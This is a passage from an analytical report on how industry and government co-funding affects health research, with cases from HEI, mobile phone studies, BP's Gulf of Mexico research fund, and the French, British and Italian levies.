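The auditors did not accept this. HEI recorded EPA's work and industry's work as separate cost categories in its own accounts, and it also received money from the US Agency for International Development, the Hewlett Foundation and California's air regulator. The auditors recommended that EPA get proper records or refuse the costs, and that it check HEI's claims before paying them until HEI fixed its financial management. EPA's managers had the final decision.

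HEI's defence was sensible, since spending from a pooled fund can't be traced to one sponsor and it would be odd to have separate reviewers for EPA and the car makers. But the defence depended on both sides paying equally for one shared programme, and outsiders could confirm that only if HEI kept good records. The auditors gave no opinion on the quality of HEI's research, so the case has little bearing on whether sponsors influenced it.

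### Does industry pay to gain time?

Michaels (2020) writes in *Science for Sale* that few chief executives respond to worries about a product by hiring the best scientists to find out whether the worries are justified. In his view, their usual instinct is to "take the low road", with help from experts who sell doubt. He is criticizing that trade in hired science, which HEI's rules exclude. But if his view of companies is right, their willingness to pay for HEI still needs explaining, and one possible explanation is that they want to gain time.

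The sums involved make the suspicion plausible. If a new emission rule would cost manufacturers $100 million a year, each month of delay would save them about $8.3 million, which is more than HEI received from all its industry contributors in the year to June 2025. If supporting HEI postponed one such rule by a month, the companies would recover more than a year's contributions without influencing any of HEI's results.

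HEI's research has sometimes been slow, as the carbon monoxide study was. The rules that protect the science take time to follow, and dropping some of them would make it easier for sponsors to influence the research.

But showing that companies benefit from slow research doesn't prove that they slowed it. EPA itself asked for the carbon monoxide study. HEI can also reply that it cannot make a regulator wait, as California showed when it kept its own figure for the cancer risk from diesel. An agency that waits for HEI chooses to do so, sometimes because an unfinished study gives it an excuse to put off a difficult decision.

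### Taking the model to asbestos

HEI's founders designed it for a dispute between one regulator and one industry. Around 1990 a sister organisation, Health Effects Institute–Asbestos Research, applied the model to asbestos, a fireproofing mineral whose fibres cause cancer and lung disease. Owners of schools and offices had to decide whether to remove it, at great expense, or leave it in place. EPA and private parties with an interest in the answer funded the organisation, which published *Asbestos in Public and Commercial Buildings* in 1991.

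The report concluded that exposure was low for ordinary occupants of well-maintained buildings, but it distinguished them from the caretakers and maintenance workers who might disturb the material. People argued about this conclusion, probably because an owner who wanted to avoid the cost of removal could quote the first half and a union representing caretakers could quote the second.

The asbestos programme also lacked some of the protection that HEI has in its own research. The 1991 report reviewed existing literature. The blinding that protected the carbon monoxide study does not work in a review, because the experts already know what each study found when they decide how much weight to give it. Critics therefore have more reason to ask who the experts are and who is paying them, and balancing the sponsors addresses only part of that concern.

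### Taking the model to oil and gas

HEI Energy studies people's exposure to pollution from oil and gas production and the possible health effects. It grew out of a special committee that the Health Effects Institute set up to plan research on drilling in shale and similar rock. Its money comes from government agencies, the oil and gas industry and foundations, and its directors have no affiliation with the sponsors, according to HEI Energy's *Our mission*.

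The government appears to pay for most of HEI's energy research. In the two years to June 2025, HEI earned $7.5 million from EPA's energy contracts and spent $7.6 million on energy research. Some of the EPA money may have gone on overheads, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but industry is unlikely to have paid for a large share of the studies themselves. An oil company therefore probably has less financial influence over this programme than a car maker has over the core one.

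But sponsors have more access to the science. The table compares the core programme's current policy with HEI Energy's *Disclosure and Management of Conflicts of Interest* (2020).

| Activity | HEI's current policy | HEI Energy's 2020 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Serving on the research or review committee | Closed to sponsors' employees | Closed to sponsors' employees |
| Commenting on a draft call for applications | Open to sponsors | Open to sponsors |
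| Helping with site visits | Open to sponsors' employees with the best expertise | Open to sponsors' employees with the best expertise |
| Helping to review a study's progress | No provision for sponsors' employees | Open to sponsors' employees with the best expertise |
| Acting as an outside reviewer of a study's final report | No provision for people linked to sponsors | Open to people linked to sponsors who have unique expertise |
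| Acting as an outside reviewer of a Special Report | Open to people linked to sponsors who have unique expertise | Same general rules as for other outside reviews |

The difference over final reports matters most. Under the 2020 energy rules, an oil company scientist could comment on a study of pollution from oil wells before it was published. The Energy Review Committee, which includes no employees of sponsors, would still decide what to do with the comments. But a reviewer can press for softer wording or an extra caveat, and the committee may find it hard to resist a specialist who knows the equipment better than its members do.

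Sponsors can also learn about a study early. HEI Energy (2020) tells its researchers that it may send sponsors an abstract and a statement of work once both parties have signed the contract. Changing the scope then requires a written agreement between HEI Energy and the researcher's institution, so the information does not let a company alter the study, though it could help the company prepare its response.

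These provisions have some bearing on current work. The annual report for 2025 lists 21 outside reviewers for the energy programme, three of whom work for organisations that support HEI financially: one each from ExxonMobil Biomedical Sciences, API and EPA. The others include university scientists, a state pollution official and a member of a community organisation. None of the reviewers listed for the core programme works for a car maker or EPA, but two of the global programme's reviewers work for the Clean Air Fund, a charity that helps to pay for that programme.

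HEI's list does not show who reviewed which report, a significant omission because the rules on industry reviewers differ by type of report. The energy programme's publications that year included its first research reports by outside teams and the Health Effects Institute's *Roadmap to Health* (2025), a Special Report on how to assess the combined effects of many environmental, social and economic exposures. The core programme's rules would also have let the oil industry employees review a Special Report, but only the 2020 energy rules clearly allow them to review a team's measurements of pollution near wells.

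This is even less certain because the Health Effects Institute's current policy refers to the "applicable" research and review committees, so it may now cover the energy programme as well. If it does, the stricter rule on final reports would apply to everyone.

The published findings do not suggest that industry controlled the programme. A team led by Meredith Franklin of the University of Toronto concluded that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Jennifer Baka's team at Pennsylvania State University found small increases of barium and strontium in drinking water in some areas, linked to leaks or spills. A finding from a Colorado State University team was more favourable to the industry, suggesting that the state's rule keeping wells 2,000 feet from homes helps limit exposures that could harm health.

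All three teams measured pollution rather than illness. That is a sensible first step, because researchers need to know how much pollution people breathe or drink, and the miners and truckers studies showed how much trouble arises when nobody has measured it. But it also means these teams have not yet answered the question most likely to hurt the sponsors, which is whether wells make the people living near them sick more often. An answer could take some time, since HEI Energy had written its rules by July 2020 and published its first research reports five years later. Meanwhile, HEI could clear up the doubt about its reviewers at almost no cost by printing the title of the report next to each reviewer's name.

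## What happened when mobile phone companies paid into joint research?

Mobile phone research is a better test of whether joint funding can work outside HEI than the asbestos and oil and gas programmes, which HEI ran itself or through sister bodies. From 1993 onwards, phone companies paid into three efforts to find out whether handsets harm their users. The American effort, Wireless Technology Research (WTR), spent $28 million and ended with its director and its sponsor attacking each other in public. Britain's programme split the cost between government and industry, and both were still paying at the end. Interphone, a study in 13 countries, received industry money through an international cancer organisation, but its scientists spent years arguing about what they had found.

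All three faced the question of whether years of weak exposure to a phone's radio waves could cause brain cancer or other harm. A user's head absorbs some of the radio energy from a phone held to the ear. Unlike X-rays, radio waves cannot strip electrons from atoms, and a phone's power is too low to heat tissue harmfully, so any harm would have to arise in some other way. GAO's *Research and Regulatory Efforts on Mobile Phone Health Issues* (2001) gives a phone's maximum power as 0.6 watts, compared with at least 600 for a microwave oven.

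### The American programme

In 1993 a Florida man, David Reynard, appeared on the television show Larry King Live to discuss his lawsuit, which blamed his late wife's brain tumour partly on her mobile phone. According to Multinational Monitor's *Calling for Cell Phone Safe*, industry executives responded that thousands of studies had proved phones safe, a claim others disputed. The FDA offered to run a joint research programme with the industry's trade association, CTIA. The association declined, mainly because it feared government involvement would slow things down. It promised $25 million over five years to a research group of its own, and its president, Thomas Wheeler, picked the epidemiologist George Carlo to run it.

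CTIA at first paid the group month by month, and GAO warned that this could raise doubts about the group's objectivity. In 1995 the group became WTR, a nonprofit separate from CTIA. Gregson reported in *Carlo* (1997), an article for the trade paper RCR Wireless News, that the companies paid CTIA, which deposited the research money in a blind trust.

CTIA decided when to pay into the trust, which could protect only the money it had received. RCR Wireless' *Research Fund May Fall $4M Short of Goal* described a budget that listed the first year's deposit as $450,000. In the same year, CTIA spent nearly $1.5 million on staff, scientific spokespeople, media tracking, opinion polls and other non-research items. Deposits later rose to about $5 million a year, but Arthur Guy, one of WTR's leaders, said cash flow problems had slowed the research.

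Wheeler was also telling the public that phones were safe while WTR was supposed to be investigating whether they were. Elizabeth Jacobson, a senior FDA scientist, had rebuked him for this in 1993, writing that her agency's job was to protect health and safety, "not to 'reassure consumers'".

WTR's other weakness was its limited oversight of Carlo, who chaired its three-person board, managed its daily work and did not report to CTIA or any other body. Harvard's Center for Risk Analysis coordinated outside scientists who reviewed the programme. In July 1997 these reviewers complained to Carlo that WTR was not always open about its finances and did not always follow expert advice on what to study. Carlo later told GAO that WTR should have been more transparent, but that many outside experts had shaped its research.

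In *Telecommunications* (1994), GAO urged FDA and EPA to help keep the research independent, perhaps by helping to select proposals. FDA replied that it would help oversee the work if asked. But no federal agency oversaw it, and FDA officials said WTR rarely sought their advice.

By March 1997 WTR had spent about $15 million over four years and had no results on the biological effects of phone radiation. Carlo said he was developing equipment to give cells and animals controlled doses, and that researchers could use it for 20 years. Other specialists had criticised the animal equipment at a conference the year before. The scientists and officials GAO interviewed in 2000 and 2001 thought some of WTR's research was useful, but questioned its choice of projects and how little it had produced for the money.

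### How Carlo and Wheeler fell out

Carlo says the quarrel began in 1995, when he found that digital phones interfered with heart pacemakers. By his account, the industry cut off his funding and restored it only after he agreed to avoid several subjects, including phone use in cars. Gregson reported that in 1996 CTIA also ended a WTR project on measuring how much radiation users absorb. The project was meant to become the basis for certifying phones.

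WTR's scientists refused to continue until they had protection from lawsuits, and Wheeler did not want phone companies exposed to unlimited costs. Carlo said the argument wasted a year. In a book written with the journalist Martin Schram, he claimed that Wheeler had proposed moving the research into CTIA's own foundation, supposedly to shield him from lawsuits. CTIA denied interfering. According to *Carlo book points finger at CTIA, Wheeler* (Gregson, 2000), the association said that Carlo had run WTR with complete independence and that it had paid the full $25 million, plus nearly $3 million for other research.

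Both accounts could be largely true. CTIA did eventually pay, and Carlo did choose the studies, but an organisation that cannot count on its next payment will struggle to plan animal experiments lasting several years.

In May 1999, as the money ran out, Carlo announced that two unfinished lines of research raised concerns. One had found micronuclei, a sign of genetic damage, in human blood cells exposed to phone radiation. The other, by his account, had found a statistically significant increase in a rare type of brain tumour among phone users. Nobody had finished analysing the tumour data, and the scientist in charge disagreed with Carlo's reading of them. The tumour study, published the following year, reported no association between phone use and brain tumours.

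Isolated results of this kind are common. If researchers compare phone users with other people on ten unrelated kinds of tumour, they have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if phones have no effect. Carlo defended the early announcement by saying that the possible threat to the public was too serious to wait. That is a reasonable ground for publishing quickly, but not for presenting a result in a way that the person who produced it rejects.

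In October 1999 Carlo wrote to the industry's chief executives that some companies had ignored his findings and falsely told consumers that phones were safe. Wheeler replied that Carlo had told CTIA's board the results posed no threat to public health.

CTIA then accepted the government involvement it had once refused. Under an agreement signed in June 2000, FDA advised on which studies to fund and reviewed the results, while CTIA paid for everything and made the final decision on who got the money. Edward Markey, a Democratic congressman, objected that the industry could "handcuff a federal agency", RCR Wireless reported. The agreement did give CTIA more formal power over the choice of studies than it had had under WTR, although CTIA promised to follow FDA's advice and at first followed it without changes.

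The FDA now says that the follow-up studies are complete and found no association between phone radiation and harm to health. In a more recent Japanese experiment, reported in *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity* (2026), 0.08 per cent of immature red blood cells had micronuclei in both exposed and unexposed rats. A chemical known to damage DNA raised the figure to 0.54 per cent, so the test could detect damage. Results from rat bone marrow can't be compared directly with WTR's tests on human blood in a dish, but WTR's most worrying laboratory result looks weaker than it did in 1999.

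### Britain's shared programme

The British government set up an expert group under Sir William Stewart in 1999 to examine the possible risks of mobile phones and their base stations, the masts and smaller transmitters that connect calls. In May 2000 the group recommended a research programme funded jointly by the phone companies and the public sector and overseen by a "demonstrably independent panel". The Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research (MTHR) Programme began in 2001 with £7.36 million, half from each side.

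Government and industry contributed roughly equal shares of the core funding, which eventually reached about £12 million, according to the MTHR Programme's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2012* (2013). Government departments and companies added about £1.6 million for projects outside the main priorities. An independent committee set the priorities, chose the projects and supervised them. Stewart was its first chairman, and other members of his expert group also sat on it. They had already said that the uncertainties justified precaution, so it would have been hard to dismiss them as biased towards the industry.

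The committee funded only 16 of the 82 proposals that arrived after its first call, according to the MTHR Programme's *Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme Report 2007* (2007). Many people worried more about base stations than about handsets, but the committee resisted public pressure and gave only five of its first 28 projects to base stations, because a handset exposes the head to thousands of times more radiation than a base station does.

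Its rules for experiments on volunteers dealt with several faults in earlier research. Each person wore the same specially built phone under three conditions: a realistic phone signal, a steady radio wave of the same frequency, and no meaningful signal. As in HEI's carbon monoxide study, the order was random and the tests were blind, so a headache caused by an awkward headset would be as likely with the signal off as with it on.

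Earlier experiments had suggested that phone signals speed up people's reactions. Researchers at the University of Essex repeated the tests with 168 volunteers and found no reliable difference. Other teams found no convincing evidence that signals cause symptoms in people who believe they are hypersensitive to them. A study of almost 1,400 young children with cancer, each matched with four healthy children, found no link between the disease and the mother's exposure to base stations during pregnancy. A comparison of about 800 leukaemia patients with 600 other people found no link between leukaemia and regular phone use.

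The results suited the phone industry, except for the finding that using a phone while driving impaired performance even with a hands-free kit, though no more than some other distractions in the car. Because no study in the programme showed phones causing cancer, there is no evidence of how its sponsors would have treated such a result.

The programme closed in 2012 after 31 projects and almost 60 journal papers. Its committee saw no need for more research in the areas its final report covered. The Department of Health took over the remaining work, including a long-term study of phone users called COSMOS, on behalf of the same funders, who had evidently not lost faith in joint research. The programme's reassuring results did not end public alarm. Its 2007 report had found no link between brain cancer and phone use over less than ten years, but in 2010 several British newspapers presented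 the Interphone study as evidence that phones cause brain cancer.

### Interphone's firewall

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) coordinated the Interphone study, which began in 2000. National teams interviewed people with brain tumours and similar people without them about their past phone use. The British programme helped pay for the British part.

IARC's *Interphone study reports on mobile phone use and brain cancer risk* (2010) gives the total cost as about €19.2 million.

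| Source of money | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| National and local funders | €9.9 million | 52% |
| European Commission | €3.7 million | 19% |
| Phone industry, through the firewall | €3.5 million | 18% |
| Phone industry, mostly through taxes and fees collected by governments | About €1.5 million | 8% |
| Phone industry, paid directly to the Canadian and French teams | €0.5 million | 3% |

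The International Union Against Cancer (UICC) served as a firewall between the companies and the scientists. Two trade bodies, the Mobile Manufacturers Forum and the GSM Association, each gave UICC €1.75 million, and it managed the money and oversaw how the scientists used it. According to IARC's *Funding*, the Interphone study group alone decided which analyses to run, how to interpret them and what to publish. The companies could see results no earlier than seven days before publication, when the scientists could also brief consumer groups and other organisations in confidence.

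About a third of the industry's €5.5 million did not go through UICC. British phone operators also paid directly to extend the research to younger and older people. Several separate contracts protected the scientists' independence when companies paid directly, but a critic had to trust all of these as well as the firewall.

### The result that divided its authors

The teams did their interviews between 2000 and 2005. In 2001 GAO expected results in 2004, but the main paper appeared only in May 2010. It covered 2,708 people with glioma and 2,409 with meningioma, two types of brain tumour, and reported odds ratios, which for a rare disease are close to relative risks.

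| Phone use, compared with people who were never regular users | Glioma (95% confidence interval) | Meningioma (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any regular use | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.94) | 0.79 (0.68 to 0.91) |
| First use at least ten years earlier | 0.98 (0.76 to 1.26) | 0.83 (0.61 to 1.14) |
| Heaviest tenth of users, at least 1,640 hours in total | 1.40 (1.03 to 1.89) | 1.15 (0.81 to 1.62) |

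The researchers suspected that the first row shows a lower risk of brain tumours among phone users because healthy people who did not use phones were less willing to be interviewed. They did not believe that phones prevent about a fifth of brain tumours, as the row would imply if taken literally.

Suppose that phones have no effect on tumour risk, and that 60 per cent of people use them, whether or not they have a tumour. Every patient agrees to an interview, but only 60 per cent of healthy users and 50 per cent of healthy non-users do. For every 100 healthy people invited, the researchers interview 36 users and 20 non-users, a ratio of 1.8. Among patients, the ratio is 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5 ÷ 1.8, or 0.83, which makes phones appear to protect against tumours.

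The argument over the heaviest users centred on this bias. If it lowered their figure as much as everyone else's, the true odds ratio for glioma would be 1.40 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.7. But people with brain tumours may overestimate their past phone use, especially on the side of the head where the tumour grew, which would raise the figure. Some of the heaviest users reported implausible amounts of use. Researchers could not tell from the interviews which error was larger, and both sides had a reasonable case.

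Martine Hours, who led the French team, said in 2008 that a third of the researchers thought the extra tumours among long-term users came from bias, a third thought the effect was real, and the rest thought nobody could tell. Elisabeth Cardis, who led the whole Interphone study, agreed, according to WEEP News (2008), which reposted an article from the newsletter Microwave News. The researchers who blamed bias and those who thought the effect was real could not agree on a reanalysis meant to deal with the bias, so it went into an online appendix, according to the CDC's *Reflections on the INTERPHONE Study of Cell Phones and Brain Cancer*.

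The published conclusion was a compromise: there were "suggestions of an increased risk" of glioma among the heaviest users, but bias and error prevented a causal interpretation. But Cardis told Microwave News that she thought the results "show a real effect". Daniel Krewski, an Interphone author who had led HEI's reanalysis of the fine-particle studies, told WNYC Studios' *Cell Phone Cancer Study Provides Few Answers* that there was no clear evidence of increased risk. Two other Interphone investigators co-wrote a sceptical review, *Mobile Phones, Brain Tumors, and the Interphone Study* (Swerdlow, Feychting and colleagues, 2011).

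Outsiders were just as divided. The Los Angeles Times (2010) relayed a comparison of the manufacturers' account of the results with the British coverage. The Sunday Times had said that half an hour of calls a day for ten years raised the risk of brain cancer, and the Telegraph pointed out that the industry had paid for a quarter of the study. The firewall may have protected the scientists, but journalists still treated the industry's money as a reason for doubt.

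In May 2011 IARC classified radio waves as possibly carcinogenic to humans, mainly because of studies of phones and brain tumours. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these studies. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use*, accept that phones are unlikely to have started the tumours in these studies, because brain tumours take around 30 years to develop. They propose that phone use makes existing tumours grow faster.

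### Which problems came from the funding?

WTR's design caused much of its trouble. CTIA picked the director, controlled the timing of payments and ran a publicity campaign with money from the same health budget. Its members were also defendants in the lawsuits that frightened the scientists. A government co-sponsor could have pressed for regular payments and a proper board, and a separate review committee like HEI's could have examined the tumour study before anyone announced its results. Making Carlo independent of CTIA was only a partial fix, because it left nobody with authority over him.

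Any programme would have faced some of WTR's difficulties. Lifetime experiments on rats were expensive, and Carlo thought they could cost $8 million to $10 million more than he had left. Researchers would have needed to repeat an experiment that unexpectedly showed a sign of genetic damage, no matter who had paid for it, and people with brain tumours would still have sued.

Funding is a poor explanation for the split within Interphone. Both sides worked on the same study under largely the same rules, and the scientist in charge of this partly industry-funded project was among those most inclined to see a risk. The dispute arose mainly because the study relied on people's memories of years of phone calls. The study's organisation probably also contributed to the long delay, because 21 scientists had to agree on one interpretation of their own work. HEI's practice of printing a separate committee's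 commentary with each report might have let the public see the results sooner, though it would not have settled whether phones cause cancer.

Britain's programme had the soundest funding arrangement of the three, but it studied easier questions. A blinded experiment lasting about an hour can give a fairly clear answer about reaction times. The programme left the harder question, whether decades of phone use cause cancer, largely to Interphone and COSMOS.

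| | WTR | British programme | Interphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Phone companies, through CTIA | Government and industry, in roughly equal shares | Mostly public funders, with 29% from industry |
| Who chose the studies? | Carlo and WTR, with outside advice | An independent committee | The study group chose the analyses |
| Who could stop publication? | Apparently not CTIA. Carlo announced unfinished results himself | No sponsor had a say in the results, and the programme published a final report on every completed project | Only the study group, whose disagreements delayed the main paper |
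| Who accepted the findings? | CTIA denied that they showed a danger, but paid for follow-up studies | Both sponsors continued to fund research, though public alarm persisted | The authors agreed on a text but not on what it meant, and the press and manufacturers also read it differently |

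## Should industry's payment be voluntary or compulsory?

In the American mobile phone programme, the industry's trade association could slow the research by paying late. The oil company BP, by contrast, paid all of a voluntary $500 million pledge, even though some of the research embarrassed it. A compulsory levy takes away industry's power to slow research by paying late, but it also puts the government in charge of the money, and a government may cut it or spend it on something else, as seems to have happened in France.

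### Speed or security

Voluntary funding can start quickly because it doesn't require a new law. BP made its pledge 34 days after the explosion that caused the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. The Gambling Act of 2005 gave British ministers the power to impose a levy on gambling companies, but they first used it in 2025. A company that has chosen to pay may also be more willing to open its records or lend its engineers, whose knowledge researchers often need.

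When payment is voluntary, as at HEI, a company can withdraw its money, and both gratitude and fear of losing that money may make a research body reluctant to offend the company. Voluntary funds also reward companies that let others pay. Suppose ten companies each give £1 million a year to study a hazard they share. A company that drops out saves £1 million and still benefits from £9 million of research. If enough companies drop out for this reason, the fund collapses.

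A compulsory levy prevents companies from withdrawing their funding, and it leaves researchers under no obligation to them. But a levy on companies does not oblige the government to maintain its own support, and the payments to HEI that fell came from EPA, a public agency. Companies that pay voluntarily do not always withdraw, either. The phone companies in Britain's mobile phone programme were still paying when it closed.

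### Who controlled BP's $500 million?

The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI) began with a phone call from BP's chief scientist to Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, according to *From Disaster to Understanding* (2021), a history of the programme. BP announced the initiative on 24 May 2010, while oil was still pouring from the well. The company chose a panel of six scientists, including Colwell, to decide how to divide most of the money. On 16 June the White House threw the plan into confusion by saying that BP would consult the governors of the Gulf states, Mascarelli reported in *White House stalls oil-slick research*.

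Neither BP nor the governors looked like neutral managers. The environmental group NRDC argued in *BP Is Poised to Obstruct or Buy Scientific Research in the Gulf* that BP should hand the money to an independent body such as the National Academy of Sciences. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Don't spill gulf research funds* (2010) called the governors the "least qualified of all" because their job includes bringing money into their states.

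BP had given people grounds for suspicion. Bresnahan (2010), in *BP accused of 'buying academic silence'*, reported that the company was also hiring scientists for its legal defence, under contracts that stopped them publishing for at least three years or until the government approved the company's plan for restoring the Gulf. Goldenberg (2011) reported in The Guardian that BP officials had discussed by email how to influence scientists paid from the research fund. One official asked whether the company could "direct" money to a specific study, according to Newser's *Emails Show BP Trying to Tamper With Oil Spill Studies* (2011).

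The final agreement created a 20-member research board. BP appointed ten members, and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a nonprofit whose members are the five Gulf governors, appointed the other ten. Each governor nominated two, according to the University of South Florida's *C-IMAGE*. All 20 needed a research record, and none could be a BP employee or a political appointee. But BP and the Alliance could each dismiss their own appointees at any time without giving a reason.

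The board tried to decide by consensus. If that failed, a decision needed two-thirds of the members, or 14 of the full 20, so the ten members BP chose could not win a vote without four of those the governors chose. Deadlock favoured BP, however, because if the board could not agree on how to spend a year's money, BP could, after consulting the board, design another way to distribute it.

The agreement, which GoMRI (2015) published with notes for researchers, gave BP more influence before the board chose projects than afterwards.

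| Decision | BP's power |
|---|---|
| Changing the research themes | BP had to agree |
| Inviting proposals | BP and the Alliance both had to approve the text |
| Choosing projects | None. The board did not have to consult BP |
| Designing and running studies | None. Researchers had to certify that BP had no input |
| Publishing results | None in general. BP could remove its own confidential information from a paper, or delay disclosure of an invention by up to 60 days for a patent application |
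| Ending the payments | BP could stop if concerns about progress, quality or misuse of money remained unresolved after 90 days |

BP's power over the research themes mattered less than it might have, because the original five already covered dispersants, damage to wildlife and public health. Its power to stop paying was more worrying, because BP itself decided whether its concerns had been resolved. BP evidently never used that power to keep the money, since GoMRI reports spending the full $500 million, with $413.1 million going to research and $86.9 million to data, outreach and administration.

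### Findings BP would not have wanted

After the spill, aircraft sprayed the oil with Corexit 9500, a chemical dispersant meant to break it up so that microbes could eat it faster. Samantha Joye of the University of Georgia and her colleagues recreated the treatment in a laboratory. When they added oil to Gulf water, one important group of oil-eating bacteria grew from about 3 per cent of the bacteria present to as much as 42 per cent, but the group stayed at about 3 per cent when they also added dispersant. Joye said oil without dispersant "degraded a heckuva lot faster", according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Study* (2015).

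GoMRI had funded the work, as the University of Georgia acknowledged, so BP had paid for a study that cast doubt on the response to its own spill. GoMRI also reposted HuffPost's *Products Used To Clean Up Gulf Oil Spill* on its website, under a headline saying that the products may have made things worse.

Laboratory conditions differ from those in the sea, and scientists still disagree about whether dispersants slow the breakdown of oil. But BP's public data also raised doubts about using dispersants. *BP Gulf Science Data Reveals Ineffectual Subsea Dispersant Injection* (2018) analysed water samples taken near the well, where responders had injected about 771,000 gallons of dispersant at the leak. Injecting more had no significant effect on the depth at which a group of persistent oil chemicals ended up, although the dispersant was supposed to keep oil from rising.

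Scientists trusted GoMRI more than emergency responders did. Sempier, Ellis and Swann (2016), in *Summary Statistics from the 2016 Oil Spill Science Social Network Analysis*, asked 278 people, most of them connected with the Gulf, where they found credible and useful information about oil spills. They named federal sources 49 times and GoMRI 40 times. University researchers, who received much of GoMRI's money, accounted for 24 of the 40 GoMRI mentions. Emergency responders named federal sources 15 times and GoMRI once. The question covered usefulness as well as credibility, so the responders may have found little they could apply.

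One respondent complained that many GoMRI researchers did not understand spill response and had tested unrealistic conditions. BP's engineers might have caught such mistakes, but the agreement kept them from suggesting how to design a study. In this case, voluntary payment gave researchers little of the access to company knowledge that its supporters expect.

The spill also led to a compulsory fund of the same size. BP and Transocean, the company that operated the rig, had to pay the National Academy of Sciences $500 million for a 30-year programme when they resolved criminal charges, according to the National Academies. This fund had the independent manager that NRDC had wanted for the other one.

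### France's tax on phone masts

In France, the state and phone companies once jointly supported research on radio waves and health through a foundation, Santé et Radiofréquences. In 2011 its role passed to Anses, the public agency for food, environmental and workplace safety. A French government decree (2011) set a 4 per cent surcharge on an existing tax on radio stations, including phone masts. Anses received up to €2 million a year of the proceeds for research, and the rest paid for measurements of radio waves in the field.

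Operators used to be partners in a foundation, but now they pay a tax and are one of many groups that can comment. Anses looks for gaps and doubts in its own expert reports and asks researchers to address them, according to its latest call for proposals. Operators and manufacturers can comment through a dialogue committee, alongside campaign groups, local councils and trade unions, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Un comité de dialogue à l’ANSES*. The committee tells the agency what the public expects, but it does not award grants.

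Public control did not end the distrust. Agir-ESE's *Exposition aux ondes* reports that Anses has since reviewed nearly a thousand new studies and found no demonstrated link between radio waves and cancer. But Belpomme (2021), a French cancer specialist, dismissed the agency's report on 5G, accusing it of dogmatically denying a link between radio waves and biological effects. Changing who pays for new studies does little to answer this criticism, because it concerns how the agency interprets the evidence.

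The money was also less secure than a tax might suggest. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had proposed a charge of €0.25 on every mobile phone sold, on the grounds that Anses needed a substantial budget of its own to put its independence beyond doubt. By 2018 the surcharge on masts was raising €8.4 million a year. That October, Eliaou and Villani (2018) tried to protect the surcharge from a change in the 2019 budget bill with *Amendement n° I-1840*, but nobody moved the amendment in the debate.

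Five years later, Anses' *Appel à projets 2023 « Radiofréquences et santé »* described the research programme as funded from ministry budgets, with help from other public bodies. That suggests the funding was no longer tied directly to the tax. Without that link, companies can keep paying the tax while the research competes for money with a ministry's other priorities.

### Britain's gambling levy

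Before 2025, British gambling companies had to give something towards research, prevention and treatment, but each decided how much. Most of the money went through a charity, GambleAware, which commissioned research and treatment. A company that disliked the charity's work could therefore give less the following year. The *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance*, from the culture department (DCMS), said the aim of a levy was to provide more money and make it "trusted", which implies that the donations were not trusted.

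The levy began in April 2025. Online betting and casino companies pay 1.1 per cent of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings. Betting shops and land-based casinos pay 0.5 per cent, and smaller sectors pay less, down to 0.1 per cent. An online company that keeps £100 million therefore owes £1.1 million. A fifth of that, £220,000, goes to research.

The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2026), so the research share should be about £24 million. Most of that share goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, which has taken over commissioning studies from GambleAware. UKRI puts its budget for the programme at an average of £20 million a year from 2025 to 2030. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry and collects the levy, also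 spends part of the research share.

Companies can no longer punish a research programme by giving less, but they still have some influence over its questions. *From gaps to roadmaps* (Taylor, 2025) explains that the Commission published research priorities in October 2025 after consulting people from across the gambling world. UKRI then runs the funding competitions, and other researchers judge the proposals.

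In May 2026 UKRI launched a research network with 19 partnerships, coordinated by a centre that four universities run, according to the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Gambling Harms Centre*. The network is only months old, so it is too early to tell whether gambling companies and their critics will accept its findings. UKRI bars companies that pay the levy from receiving its grants, but allows industry partners under certain conditions. The campaigner Will Prochaska has already objected that this could still let in organisations funded by gambling companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy*.

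Ministers have promised to use the levy only to tackle gambling harm. Within that limit, culture and Treasury ministers can change how much goes to research, according to Parallel Parliament's *Gambling* (2025). A minister facing long queues for treatment could find it easy to take money from research. The levy also rises and falls with the industry's income. If the research helped to cut the yield from every type of gambling by a tenth, the research budget would fall by about £2.4 million a year.

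### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Italy taxes drug companies on what they spend on promotion, an activity that makes people doubt company science. The tax dates from a 2003 law, and part of the money funds independent clinical research. *Independent clinical research*, a page from the Italian medicines agency (AIFA), gives the rate as 5 per cent. It is now 7 per cent under a 2021 law, according to AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution*. A company that spends €10 million on promotion, excluding staff costs, owes €700,000.

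Leaving out staff costs exempts sales representatives' pay, which can be a large part of a drug company's marketing budget. Companies also report their own spending, so the amount they are charged depends partly on their honesty.

AIFA uses its share for trials that manufacturers have little reason to run. For example, a company risks a lot by testing its best-selling drug against a cheaper rival, and may earn little from a treatment for a rare disease. Only researchers at public and non-profit institutions can apply for the funding, according to ACT EU, a European programme on clinical trials. The agency chooses the topics, although it has asked outsiders to propose some.

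The charge has supplemented company research without replacing it. Companies sponsored 505 of the 611 trials that Italy approved in 2023, or 82.7 per cent, according to AIFA. Doctors who distrust company trials therefore still have to rely on them for most new drugs.

Manufacturers could have their own doubts about AIFA's trials, because the agency negotiates the prices that the health service pays and so stands to gain when a trial finds that an old, cheap drug works as well as a new one. Compulsory payment removes the companies' control over the study but not the government's interest in the result.

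### Can a levy buy cooperation?

A company can pay a levy in full and still refuse to help researchers. This matters particularly in gambling, because online operators hold detailed records of what each customer bet, when, and how much they lost. Without those records, researchers have to rely largely on surveys, and people may forget or understate their losses.

UKRI's rules on industry partners are partly meant to get companies' help without giving them control. GoMRI's agreement contained a similar bargain. Researchers could ask BP for confidential information, but BP then had 60 days to check their paper and remove anything secret. A company has some leverage over a study that needs its data, whether its payment is voluntary or compulsory.

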